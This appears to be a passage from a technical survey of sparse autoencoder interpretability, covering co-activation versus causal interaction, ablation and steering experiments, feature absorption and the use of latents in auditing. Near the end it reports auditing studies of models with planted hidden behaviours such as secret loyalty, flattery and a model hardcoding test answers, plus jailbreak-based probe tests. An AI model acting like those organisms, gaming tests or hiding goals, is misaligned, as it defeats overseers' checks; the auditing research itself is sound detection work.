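Co-activation statistics record when latents fire. To find out what latents do, researchers ablate them (set them to zero) or steer them (raise or lower them) and measure how the model's output changes. These experiments confirm that some co-firing groups control a model's answers. They give much less evidence that the members of a group depend on one another.

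### Four relations between two latents

Take the prompt "The capital city of China is", with one latent for China and one for capital cities. The two latents can be related in at least four ways:

| Relation | Question | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Co-activation | Do both fire in the same window? | Count joint firings |
| Effect on the output | Does the China latent change the answer? | Ablate it and compare the outputs |
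| Effect on a later latent | Does the China latent change a latent in a later layer? | Ablate it and record the later latent's strength |
| Interaction | Does the effect of one latent depend on the other? | Ablate each alone, then both |

Two latents can interact only if both are active, because ablating an inactive latent changes nothing. But they don't have to fire on the same token. For example, one latent might fire on "China" and another on "capital", with a later attention layer combining the two.

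Two latents in the same layer can't affect each other on the same token, because the encoder computes both from the same activation vector. The links in a single-layer co-activation graph are therefore never causal. The decoder only adds their vectors together, so any interaction between the two latents has to arise in the model's later, non-linear computation.

### Calculating an interaction

Let E be the drop in some measure of the output when researchers ablate a latent. Then

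interaction = E(A and B) − E(A) − E(B).

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) gives an example with two feedforward layers of GPT-2 small. The task is to complete a range of years with a later year than the first, and performance is the average score of the correct endings minus that of the incorrect ones. Ablating one layer lowers this difference by 0.374, ablating the other lowers it by 0.517, and ablating both lowers it by 1.107. The interaction is 1.107 − 0.374 − 0.517 = 0.216, which is positive because the layers' functions overlap, so each matters more when the other is ablated.

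The sign shows how a model might use two latents. In these invented cases, the latents together add 3 to the score of the right answer:

| How the model uses A and B | Ablate A | Ablate B | Ablate both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds their contributions | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Needs both | 3 | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| Needs either one | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

A later layer that responds only to the combination "red circle" would produce a negative interaction between the red and circle latents when researchers switch them off. So would a chain in which latent A affects the output only through latent B. Measuring A's effect on B can help separate these cases. The signs reverse if researchers start with both latents silent and switch them on, because switching on only one has no effect when the model needs both.

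Whether two latents interact also depends on the output measure. If each adds 2 to the log-odds of an answer and nothing else contributes, they don't interact in log-odds. But ablating one lowers the answer's probability from 98% to 88%, and ablating both lowers it to 50%, so the interaction in probability is 28 percentage points.

*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports the effects of ablating SAE latents three at a time in a model of gene activity. The joint effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects in 94.1% of 5,000 cases and larger in only 0.14%. The paper concludes that the model has no gates that require several of these latents at once. That doesn't follow, because ablating the inputs of such a gate also gives a joint effect smaller than the sum. The result is better evidence that these latents don't act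 as backups for each other.

Backups do exist among attention heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examines eleven heads in GPT-2 small, some of which take over when others fail. Ablating all eleven together lowered the model's preference for the right answer by 1.30, almost twice the sum of their separate effects (0.67). For eleven random heads, the joint effect was close to the sum.

For larger groups, *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) proposes measuring the share of variation in the model's behaviour that the latents' individual effects can't explain. To calculate it, researchers repeatedly keep a random selection of a prompt's active latents and ablate the rest. Adding terms for pairs of latents shows how much of that share comes from pairwise interactions. The measure can be low even when latents depend strongly on each other. If a behaviour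 requires both of two latents and each is kept half the time, individual effects still explain two thirds of the variation, so the measure is only 0.33.

### Similar activity, different effects

Two latents can fire on the same token and have nearly the same label but still differ in what they do. In *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) asked a model the colour of grass and found two latents for "green" active on the same token. Inhibiting one changed the answer from green to red, but inhibiting the other had no effect.

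The latent that had seemed to do nothing connected mainly to later latents for hexadecimal colour codes. When Goel and colleagues instead asked the model for the hex value of green, inhibiting this latent changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue. So when ablating a latent has no effect, that shows only that the latent doesn't matter for that output on that prompt.

To find a latent's important connections, the researchers weighted its links to later latents by how often the two latents fire together, because a strong link matters little if they are seldom active on the same text. They then gave a language model ten groups of three to five similar latents and asked it to predict which one in each group would change a given answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing gives 0.5, it scored 0.446 with the usual descriptions and 0.355 when it was also given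 the weighted connections. Co-activation helped when combined with the model's weights, but the predictions were still poor.

Part of the difficulty is that a latent can respond to a concept without making the model produce it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, distinguishes latents that capture patterns in the input from latents with an understandable effect on the output, and reports that few latents do both well. Co-activation graphs group latents by when they fire, so a group may contain both kinds.

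The size of an association can also mislead. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares association coefficients with the measured effects of steering. For the directions with the largest coefficients, the coefficient was typically 130 to 400 times the steering effect and had the wrong sign in 21% to 50% of cases, depending on the setting. An attribution score, which estimates the effect of a small change from the model's computation, had the right sign in all 380 cases and was almost exactly the right size. It became much less reliable when the researchers steered far beyond a latent's normal range.

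### Swapping countries and questions

The most detailed intervention study of co-firing groups is by Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*. They looked for groups of latents in Gemma 2 2B that represent a concept, such as China, or a relation, such as "capital city of". Their method has five steps:

1. Give the model a prompt with three completed examples, such as the capitals of Peru, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, followed by an unfinished sentence about China.
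2. In each layer, keep every latent that is among the five most active on at least one token.
3. Link two latents in adjacent layers if the correlation between their strengths across the prompt's tokens exceeds 0.9.
4. Drop latents that fire on more than 1% of tokens in a large corpus, and treat each connected group that remains as a component.
5. Ablate each component and measure how far the model's probabilities for the next token change.

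Usually only two or three components had a large effect. Before ablation, the model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97% as the capital of China. Ablating the China component made "Madrid" the top answer, at 39%, followed by other capitals. Ablating the capital component made the top answers "the", "China" and "Beijing", so the predictions still related to China but no longer favored its capital.

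Deng and colleagues then tried to replace one answer with another. They ablated the component for the concept or relation in the prompt and amplified a different one, using newly worded questions without examples. When the prompt asked for China's capital, for instance, replacing both China with Nigeria and "capital" with "language" led the model to answer "English". The table shows how often such replacements succeeded:

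| Task | Change the concept | Change the relation | Change both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital, currency and language of 10 countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translation of 11 words into three languages | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Five transformations of 8 verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

In the larger Gemma 2 9B, the rates for country facts were 93%, 97% and 92%. For verbs, changing the relation to "first letter" worked in 81% of cases, but changing it to "synonym", "antonym" or "past tense" never worked. The researchers suggest that attention heads represent these broader relations better than a single component could.

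These results support composition. Ten country components and three relation components can together produce answers to 30 questions, and each keeps its role across many combinations. If changing the country and changing the relation succeeded independently, both would succeed in about 89% of cases (0.96 × 0.93), close to the observed 90%. For translation, the same calculation gives 74%, above the observed 64%, so words and languages may be harder to separate.

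But the China and capital latents are in different components, so the co-activation graph has no link between them. Here the graph identified the parts but did not show that the model combined them.

The latents in a component may fire together largely because they detect the same signal at different layers. Each layer of Gemma adds its output to the activation vector it receives, so a direction for "China" can persist through many layers, and the SAE at each layer may have its own latent for it. Eight of the ten country components began in the first layer, and the China component spanned nearly every layer. The relation components were mostly in the second half of the model.

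### Are the components specific?

A component might change answers just by damaging the model, so Deng and colleagues ablated the components for each task and tested the model's accuracy on all three. Within a task, they left out questions whose concept-relation pair overlapped with the ablated one.

| Ablated components | Country facts | Translation | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 100% | 93% | 100% |
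| Translation | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Verbs | 73% | 64% | 63% |

The country components are quite specific, and the translation components mainly affect other translations. The verb components damage everything, which fits their poor steering results. Many failed attempts to steer verb relations also produced nonsense.

The researchers also repeated the country experiment using only the single latent whose ablation had the largest effect. The success rates fell to 83% for concepts, 83% for relations and 75% for both. Changing one latent was therefore usually enough, and using a whole component added 10 to 15 percentage points. Changing many latents is a larger intervention than changing one, so this gain doesn't show that co-activation grouped the right latents together. To test that, the researchers would need to add other latents that are equally active but not correlated with the strongest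 one, and see whether they help as much.

### Correlations from a single word

Deng and colleagues extracted components automatically but chose among them by hand. For country facts, they selected the components whose ablation changed the model's answers in the most meaningful way. For the other two tasks, no single component worked well enough, so they combined several that looked relevant. They also set the steering strengths to maximise the success rates they report. For countries, the rate was 96% at a strength of 0.10, but 54% at 0.20 and 22% at 0.25. Choosing the components and strengths using some countries and testing them on others would give a fairer estimate.

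The correlation threshold is also a weaker test than it looks. The prompt about China's capital has about 32 tokens. If two latents fire only on "China", one at strength 3 and the other at strength 7, their correlation across the prompt is exactly 1, whatever they represent. One could respond to the country and the other to the spelling of the word. Five such latents in each of two adjacent layers would produce 25 links with a correlation of 1.

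The examples in the prompt help somewhat to separate general latents from those specific to China. A latent for country names in general would also fire on "Peru" and the other countries. If it fired equally strongly on just "Peru" and "China", its correlation with a latent for China alone would be 0.70, too low for a link. Comparing prompts about China's capital, currency and language removes latents tied to one question, but all three prompts contain the word "China", so a component may consist of whatever the model represents at that word.

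More text would separate latents that differ in meaning only if it included the contexts where they usually fire. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) describes the same problem with a collection of 99 prompts. Many latents never fired on those prompts, so the co-activation correlations were not a reliable guide to how latents are related.

The result also depends on the tool used to extract the latents. Deng and colleagues tried the method on transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict a feedforward layer's output from its input. Changing the translation language succeeded about 27% of the time. For some prompts, ablating nearly all of the most active latents left the answer unchanged, perhaps because the transcoder's reconstruction error contained the relevant information.

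### Steering latents from the same cluster

If the members of a cluster work together, suppressing several of them might do more damage than suppressing the same number from different clusters. An exploratory experiment tested this on layer 7 of GPT-2 small, with prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of".

The researcher correlated latents' attribution scores instead of their activation strengths. A latent's score is its activation strength multiplied by the estimated effect of its direction on the difference between a correct and an incorrect answer, so latents that are active but irrelevant to the answer get little weight. The graph linked latents whose scores correlated at 0.7 or higher across 100 prompts, and a community-detection algorithm found four groups with ten or more members.

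The researcher then suppressed one to four latents at a time, either from one group or from different groups. At a moderate strength, suppressing more latents did more damage, but whether they came from the same group made no visible difference. High correlation between attribution scores therefore did not identify sets of latents that were especially important together.

The experiment is small, and its design could have hidden an effect. It included only the 175 latents that had a nonzero score on every prompt, so it excluded any latent active only for certain athletes or sports. The remaining latents may mainly represent wording shared by all the prompts. The experiment also compared total damage rather than interactions, and two latents with small separate effects and a large interaction could do the same total damage as two with large separate effects and no interaction.

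### Correlation graphs and attribution graphs

A correlation graph and an attribution graph of the same latents can have very different links. If an earlier latent activates both latents A and B, their correlation may be close to 1 even though neither affects the other. If A always fires at the same strength, it has no correlation with any other latent, but it could still supply most of the input that activates B.

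An attribution graph describes a single prompt. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* uses such graphs to study how GPT-2 small compares years. The latents in its graphs come from cross-layer transcoders, which describe how information moves between layers. In a typical attribution graph, a link's value is the earlier latent's activation strength multiplied by its weight on the later latent, with the attention pattern held fixed. A latent with a strength of 2 and a weight of 1.5 contributes 3 to the later latent's input.

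*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitLasso, a method between these two. It uses the same penalised regression as the nodewise LASSO graphs, but predicts each latent from latents in an earlier layer, so the layer order gives every link a direction. It needs only recorded activations, not ablations or gradients.

| | Correlation graph | CircuitLasso | Attribution graph |
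|---|---|---|---|
| Describes | A body of text | A set of prompts | One prompt |
| Meaning of a link | Two latents vary together | An earlier latent helps to predict a later one | An earlier latent contributes to a later one |
| Direction | None | From the order of the layers | From the model's computation |
| Main source of misleading links | Shared causes | Shared causes missing from the regression | Effects that change when latents change a lot |

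Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso on 16 small transformers with known circuits and one realistic language task. The circuits connected components such as attention heads, not SAE latents. On average, CircuitLasso's graphs differed from the true ones by 3.16 links, compared with 2.98 for the best attribution method they tested. Most of CircuitLasso's errors were missing links, and it took 16 seconds per task instead of 49.

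The researchers then applied the method to SAE latents in GPT-2 small, where no true circuit is available for comparison, using 8,551 sentences written to illustrate grammatical rules. Some links were plausible, such as one from a general latent for words ending in "-self" to a later latent for "himself". Another link ran from a latent for hunger and thirst to a later latent for "-self". The researchers consider this link spurious and suspect that the two concepts often appear in the same sentences. Correlations in the corpus can therefore produce a directed link between layers even after regression has adjusted for other latents.

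Another link ran from a latent about eating to a later latent for hunger and thirst. Yin and colleagues call this backwards, since people get hungry before they eat. But a model doesn't have to compute concepts in the order events happen, and the word "ate" could well help it recognise that a sentence is about hunger. Only ablating the earlier latent could show whether it affects the later one.

Ablating whole circuits gave better results. CircuitLasso's circuits preserved the model's behaviour about as well as circuits from an intervention-based method, and a small share of the links accounted for most of the effect. These results support the graph as a whole but don't confirm each link. Yin and colleagues warn against interpreting the link weights as exact causal effects.

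Yin and colleagues trained a classifier to predict people's professions from biographies, using data in which profession and gender were confounded. They ranked latents by how well each predicted the label, picked out the gender-related ones by hand and set them to zero. In Gemma 2 2B, accuracy on balanced data rose from 69.6% to 77.5%, and to 95.1% after they retrained the classifier. But this procedure relies on how each latent relates to the label rather than to other latents, so it gives little evidence about whether the latents work together.

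### Features that compute together

*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) distinguishes features that appear together from features that compute together. "Fire" and "hearth" often appear together, and in combination they suggest warmth, while "fire" and "forest" suggest destruction. Claflin argues that ordinary SAEs do not capture such combined meanings, and that this may account for part of their reconstruction error.

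To test this, Claflin trained a second network on layer 16 of OpenLLaMA-3B, a model with three billion parameters. It predicts the SAE's error from the latents' strengths using a linear part and a non-linear part based on products:

predicted error = c + Σ f_i w_i + Σ f_i f_j u_ij.

Here c is a constant, w_i is a correction for latent i, and u_ij is a correction that applies only when latents i and j are both active. The second sum runs over pairs. The network builds each u_ij from a short list of numbers for each latent, which avoids storing a separate vector for every pair.

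This reduced the error by 23%. The linear part made up 95.5% of the correction and the products only 4.5%. The linear part contains no interactions, since adding w_i to a latent's decoder direction would have the same effect. It may even reflect latents firing together without computing together. The SAE in this comparison could use only its 250 strongest latents per token. If a latent excluded by this limit usually fires with one that was kept, the correction can add the excluded latent's average contribution whenever the kept one is active.

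When Claflin trained both networks at once, the error fell by 41%. The distortion of the model's predictions fell by 50.9% with the linear part alone, 8.6% with the products alone and 51.9% with both. The products therefore added about one percentage point to the linear part's improvement.

A product term may be useful only because the SAE is missing a latent. If the model has a true feature for "red circle" but the SAE has no latent for it, the error will contain that feature's direction whenever the red and circle latents both fire. The product term can therefore be useful even if the combination has no special effect on the output.

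Claflin also looked for an effect on behaviour. Another SAE divided the second network's activity into 7,500 units, and Claflin selected one that responded strongly to texts varying in formality and emotion. Clamping this unit changed the scores of four groups of words (formal and emotional, formal and neutral, casual and emotional, casual and neutral). The effects of formality and emotion were not additive (F = 5.06, p = 0.027).

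This is an interaction between categories of words, not between latents. A unit that affected only casual, emotional words, such as "totally", would produce the same result, and the effect was concentrated in that group. The p-value is also modest for a unit selected from thousands. A direct test would ablate the formality and emotion latents separately, then together, and compare the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects.

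### Choosing a fair random group

Researchers often compare a chosen group with a random group of the same size. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), for example, describes ablating a set of latents S by subtracting their contributions from the activation vector,

x′ = x − Σ f_i d_i,

where the sum runs over S, and repeating this with random sets that contain the same number of latents.

Random latents matched only for set size are a weak control, because most are inactive on any given token. In a dictionary with 16,384 latents, of which 80 are active per token, a random set of 50 includes an average of only 0.24 active ones, so ablating the set usually changes nothing. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that removing the 50 latents most important to a classifier lowered its accuracy from 19.1% to 16.3%, while removing 50 random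 ones resulted in 19.2%. Some of that difference could come from how active the two sets were.

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) uses a stricter comparison, with control groups that match the chosen group in size, firing frequency and average strength. On one task, ablating nine chosen latents reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating each of 20 control groups left accuracy at 93.6% on average. Firing frequency and average strength alone therefore don't explain the difference. But the researchers chose the nine latents because they recurred across tasks, not because they fired together.

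Researchers can also match activation strength on the tokens where they ablate latents. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) does this for individual latents in Gemma 2 2B that respond to a single token. Ablating these latents did more damage than ablating others at the same positions, even among the quarter with the weakest activations.

Deng and colleagues did not compare their components with matched random groups. They plotted each component's size against its effect. The plot shows that some large components had little effect, but it doesn't account for strength.

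Testing whether co-activation predicts interaction also requires a control group of latents that are all active on the test prompt but independent across the wider corpus. A random group is not a fair control because its latents rarely fire together, so their interactions are trivially zero. Researchers could match the control group to a co-firing cluster by size, strength and the latents' separate effects on the output, then compare the interactions. Matching the angles between decoder directions would also help, since near-duplicate latents may interact just because they push the activation the same way. If the cluster's interactions were no larger than the control's, its latents would not be working together in any special sense, even though they often fire together.

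## Concepts spread over several latents in auditing and steering

To check whether a model represents a concept such as deception, an auditor usually looks for a latent with a matching label and sees whether it fires. Someone who wants to change the model's behaviour raises or lowers that latent's activation. Both assume that one latent covers the concept. If the dictionary spreads the concept over several latents, the chosen latent can fail to fire when the concept is present, and ablating it can leave much of the concept in place. A possible remedy is to monitor or steer a whole group of latents that fire together.

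### What a silent latent shows

Suppose an auditor has 10,000 passages, of which 1,000 contain the concept. Three latents each fire on 400 of those 1,000. Each pair fires together on 200 of them and all three fire together on 100, so at least one latent fires on 1,200 − 600 + 100 = 700. Each latent also fires on 90 passages without the concept, and no two latents share any of these.

| Alarm rule | Uses detected | False alarms | Correct alarms | Silent passages with the concept |
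|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chosen latent fires | 400 | 90 | 82% | 6.3% |
| Any of the three fires | 700 | 270 | 72% | 3.3% |
| At least two fire | 400 | 0 | 100% | 6.3% |

A passage has a 10% chance of containing the concept before any latent is checked. If one latent is checked and does not fire, the chance falls only to 6.3%. Counting a detection when any of the three latents fires gives stronger evidence of absence when none do, but it triples the false alarms. Requiring two latents to fire removes the false alarms, but only because no two latents give a false alarm on the same passage in this example.

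Checking more passages helps if the latent misses uses of a concept at random. A latent with a 40% detection rate would miss ten independent uses in a row only 0.6% of the time. But absorption makes a latent miss the same kind of case every time, so checking ten more examples of that kind adds almost nothing to the chance of detecting the concept.

### First letters in Gemma 2 2B

Spelling is a good way to measure such gaps because the correct answer is known for every word. *A is for Absorption* gave Gemma 2 2B a few words with their first letters, followed by a word whose first letter the model had to supply. It trained a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the activations at that last word, then found the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's direction and compared the latent with the probe on the remaining 20%.

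No Gemma Scope dictionary matched the probes on F1, which combines precision (the share of a latent's firings that are correct) with recall (the share of correct cases on which it fires). Letter latents in sparse dictionaries tended to have high precision but low recall, and those in dense dictionaries tended to have the reverse. Average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half.

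One latent at layer 3 seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. A latent with that score could miss up to 32% of S words, and would miss that many if it never fired on other words. In a sample prompt, it fired on most S words but not on "short", where a latent for the word "short" fired instead.

The "short" latent's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the letter. After the researchers removed the S direction from the "short" latent, ablating it no longer had a significant effect. An auditor who ablated only the main S latent would therefore have no effect on "short".

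Pooling works better for ordinary feature splitting than for absorption, where each word that the main latent misses can have its own latent, so the pool might need to be very large. In one example of splitting, from a layer 0 dictionary, one latent responded to words starting with a lowercase "l" and another to words starting with a capital "L". A probe that used both had a clearly higher F1 than a probe that used one.

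The researchers counted a case as absorption if the probe detected the letter, all the main latents for that letter were inactive, and one other latent had a dominant effect when ablated. That latent's cosine similarity with the probe also had to exceed 0.025. This similarity requirement is weak, because about one in nine random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space would meet it. Whether a latent qualifies therefore depends mostly on its effect when ablated.

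Absorption was more common in wider or sparser dictionaries. The measure probably underestimates absorption, because it leaves out cases where the main latent fires weakly or several latents share the general meaning. The measure also does not work beyond layer 17, where attention has already moved the letter information to another token. *Tree SAE* (2026) still uses the first-letter test to compare SAE designs, but spelling may not represent the broader concepts auditors look for.

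### One latent, several latents or an ordinary probe

A latent's poor performance can also come from a bad label. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested detection and steering at two layers in each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They took 500 concepts per layer from the published labels of Gemma's latents, so every concept had a latent that supposedly represented it. A detection score in the table is the probability that a passage containing the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Steering scores range from 0 to 2.

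| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | Not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen using 144 labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | Not tested |

Choosing a latent from examples instead of its label closed most of the gap to the probe. So a single latent is enough for many of these concepts, if the auditor has examples to find it with. But the word-count classifier did almost as well, so many of the concepts must be easy to recognise from vocabulary. The result may not hold for a concept such as deception, which has few characteristic words.

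In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested probes on 113 classification datasets, including some that require judging whether one sentence follows from another. They ranked latents by how much their average activation differed between the two classes and trained probes on the top few. Probes that used more latents did better on average, so single latents often missed useful information.

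The researchers then tested whether SAE probes, with 16 or 128 latents, would help someone who already had five ordinary methods and chose among them using validation data. SAE probes scored best on validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding them slightly lowered average performance on the test data. They also gave no average benefit when training data was scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled. On eight datasets where the test text differed from the training text, for example in language, ordinary probes generally transferred better.

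Adding latents to a probe can make it transfer worse. For three of the shifted tasks, a language model ranked the top eight latents by how relevant their labels seemed. In the task of recognising the phrase "living room", the highest-ranked latent responded to mentions of living rooms and the lowest to scientific equipment. On this task and a question-answering one, a probe using only the highest-ranked latent scored higher than one using all eight, by 0.024 and 0.052 on the scale of the detection scores above. For recognising politicians, the researchers concluded that the probe needed all eight.

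In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested latents on detecting harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on harmful and harmless requests, some of them disguised with jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's refusals). The test set used different requests and jailbreaks. It also included harmless requests that contained harmful-looking text, such as a request to repeat that text in capitals.

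An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, scoring above 0.999 even on the new jailbreaks. The best single latent could not fit even the training data. Probes using five or more latents closed most of the gap on familiar data, and those using about 20 could fit the training set, but these probes transferred less well to the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap to the ordinary probe.

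Part of the problem was that the SAE's latents lacked some of the information in the original activations, which choosing a different group of latents can't fix. A linear probe trained on the SAE's full reconstruction, which includes every active latent, scored 0.048 lower on the new jailbreaks than one trained on the original activations. The difference was still 0.039 with the SAEs further trained on chat data.

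Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disputes what such experiments show about SAEs. He argues that even a perfect dictionary might not make a probe with few latents generalise better than an ordinary probe. He thinks a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the latents to include or exclude some of them. Goodfire objects that evaluations with clean labels and little change in the data may underestimate SAE probes. Both objections concern the value of SAEs in general, and neither gives a reason to conclude that harmful intent is absent when a single harmful-intent latent is inactive.

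Labelled latents can still help people find errors in a dataset. Smith and colleagues noticed that a question-mark latent separated their harmless requests from the harmful ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected the dataset before running the comparison, so the ordinary probe benefited too.

### When one latent is enough for steering

AxBench steers a model while it answers ordinary instructions. A language model then rates each answer for whether it includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that gets zero on any one scores zero overall. Choosing latents from examples greatly improved detection but slightly lowered the steering score.

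To find latents that affect the output, Arad and colleagues amplify each one on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measure how much this raises the probability of the words that the latent's decoder direction points towards. High-scoring latents were mostly in the last third of the model.

Keeping only high-scoring latents raised the AxBench steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement, but they are comparing their results with the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues reported. Filtering alone multiplied the scores by about 1.9 and 1.2, so the rest must come from other differences between the two studies. Because the filter also removes any concept whose latent scores badly, the result shows that some single latents steer well, but not that most concepts have such a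 latent.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, improved the labels instead. They matched latents in Gemma 2 9B to the tags users gave posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball", and kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum. They also chose a separate steering strength for each latent. On several forums, single latents steered about as well as LoRA did in the original benchmark, though not as well as prompting. Removing a filter based on Arad and colleagues' output score made only a modest difference, so good labels seem to account for most of the gain. This study also covered only concepts for which a well-matched latent had been found.

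Steering with groups of latents has produced smaller gains. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, started with four methods that rank latents by how differently they activate on desired and undesired outputs. Increasing the number of latents from 100 to 1,500 helped at first, but performance then levelled off or fell. They also replaced half of a top-100 set with random latents from a wider pool. Some of the 32 resulting sets did better than the original, though a few would probably do so by chance even if the two kinds of set were equally good.

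Liu and colleagues then replaced some of the selected latents with close neighbours of the highest-ranked ones, giving less similar neighbours less weight. This raised the success rate in all 24 comparisons across two models and three tasks, but by only 1.4 percentage points on average (range 0.02 to 4.5). Because Liu and colleagues chose neighbours by decoder similarity, the result is evidence for recombining split latents but not for grouping latents by co-activation. In the experiment on country facts, where groups came from co-activation, a whole component beat its strongest latent by 10 to 15 points.

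How much a group of latents helps may depend on the concept's shape. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that steering with a single latent is brittle when each latent covers a small part of a curved range, because raising one latent can push the activation off the curve. In Llama 3.1 8B, they gradually moved activations from one weekday's average to another's, and the model's answers changed smoothly. Doing this with latents might require lowering the Wednesday latent while raising the Thursday one. The two would seldom fire together, so a graph of positive co-activation would not group them.

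### How audits use latents

Published audits mostly rank individual latents, then have a person or a language model read their labels. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes latents labelled "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". Anthropic's researchers used gradient-based attribution scores to find the important ones. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic also lists SAE latents among the tools it tried for investigating the model's behaviour.

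*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) uses latents to compare a panel of models. It links differences in behaviour to particular latents and tests the links with interventions. These tests guard against misleading labels, but they can still miss other latents that represent the same concept.

Experiments with planted behaviours better show how useful latents are, because the correct answer is known. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times per model with each set of tools.

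Their SAE tool lists the 50 most active latents at each token for 50 general prompts. A language model checks whether the latents at a token share a theme, and the tool discards tokens where they do not. The auditor therefore sees groups of latents that are active together at a single token, rather than groups drawn from a co-activation graph. The filter removes noise but may favour redundant latents over compositions. For example, three latents about regulation would pass easily, but the latents for an unusual combination of concepts might not.

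The SAE tool gave little benefit overall. The agent found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary questioning and 58.0% with the best tool, which generates varied text for the model to continue. The SAE tool helped most clearly with a model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, where the agent identified the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs with the tool and 1 of 16 without it. Latents for AI governance and criticism of government had led it to ask about AI policy. But this is one case selected from 56 models, and the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 runs with each of three other tools.

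Another model cheated on programming tasks by hardcoding the answers to tests. Its latents pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. The agent already had relevant evidence but did not form the right hypothesis from it, so more latents would not have solved this problem.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) uses a similar test for medical models with planted gender or race biases. Its auditor can request the most active latents, which the researchers relabelled using clinical text. Success also depends on how the biased model was made. Audits that used only the models' responses succeeded more often on models that were more likely to mention their bias.

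### Would a co-activation group find more?

An auditor can choose a co-activation group without labelled examples by starting with one latent and adding its strongest neighbours in the graph. The difficulty is that strong co-activation and better detection pull in opposite directions. Suppose two latents each detect 40% of a concept's uses. Together they detect

80% − the share of uses on which both fire.

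If two latents each fire on 40% of the uses of a concept, the pair detects between 40% of those uses, when the latents always fire together, and 80%, when they never do. A latent's most strongly linked neighbours in a co-activation graph therefore often add the least to detection.

Absorption is the extreme case. The "short" latent is useful because it fires where the main S latent does not, so a graph of positive links would leave it out. If the two latents fire together weakly, the graph may link them, but in those cases the main latent already detects the word.

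Looking for latents that rarely activate together does not solve the problem, because a latent for "table" would rarely activate with the S latent too. Longer windows would not separate "short" from "table" either, because S words appear alongside each of them in many passages.

Similar decoder directions helped to reveal absorption in the toy models but are a weaker clue here. With a similarity as low as 0.12, many candidates would probably be false positives, so an auditor would have to ablate each one to see whether it affects the answer. That test requires an output that depends on the concept, which is easy to find for spelling but much harder for deception.

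Groups of latents quickly lose specificity as they grow. If 50 average latents from a dictionary with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 80 fired independently, at least one would be active on 22% of tokens. Positive co-activation would lower this figure, but only by making the latents more redundant. Neighbours can also bring in related topics. A group built around a latent for case citations might include one for formal dates, and would then flag any dated letter.

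A co-activation group may be more useful for confirming that a concept is present than for finding every use of it. Requiring two members to fire can remove false positives, as in the worked example, as long as the members do not share them. It would not remove a false positive caused by an ambiguous word that activates both.

The first-letter task would be a good test of this. Researchers could build a group around each main letter latent without using the labels, then measure the group's recall and false alarms on held-out words. They could compare it with the main latent alone, an equally large group chosen by decoder similarity, and latents chosen with labelled examples. Reporting recall separately for words on which the main latent does not activate would show whether the group finds cases that the main latent misses.
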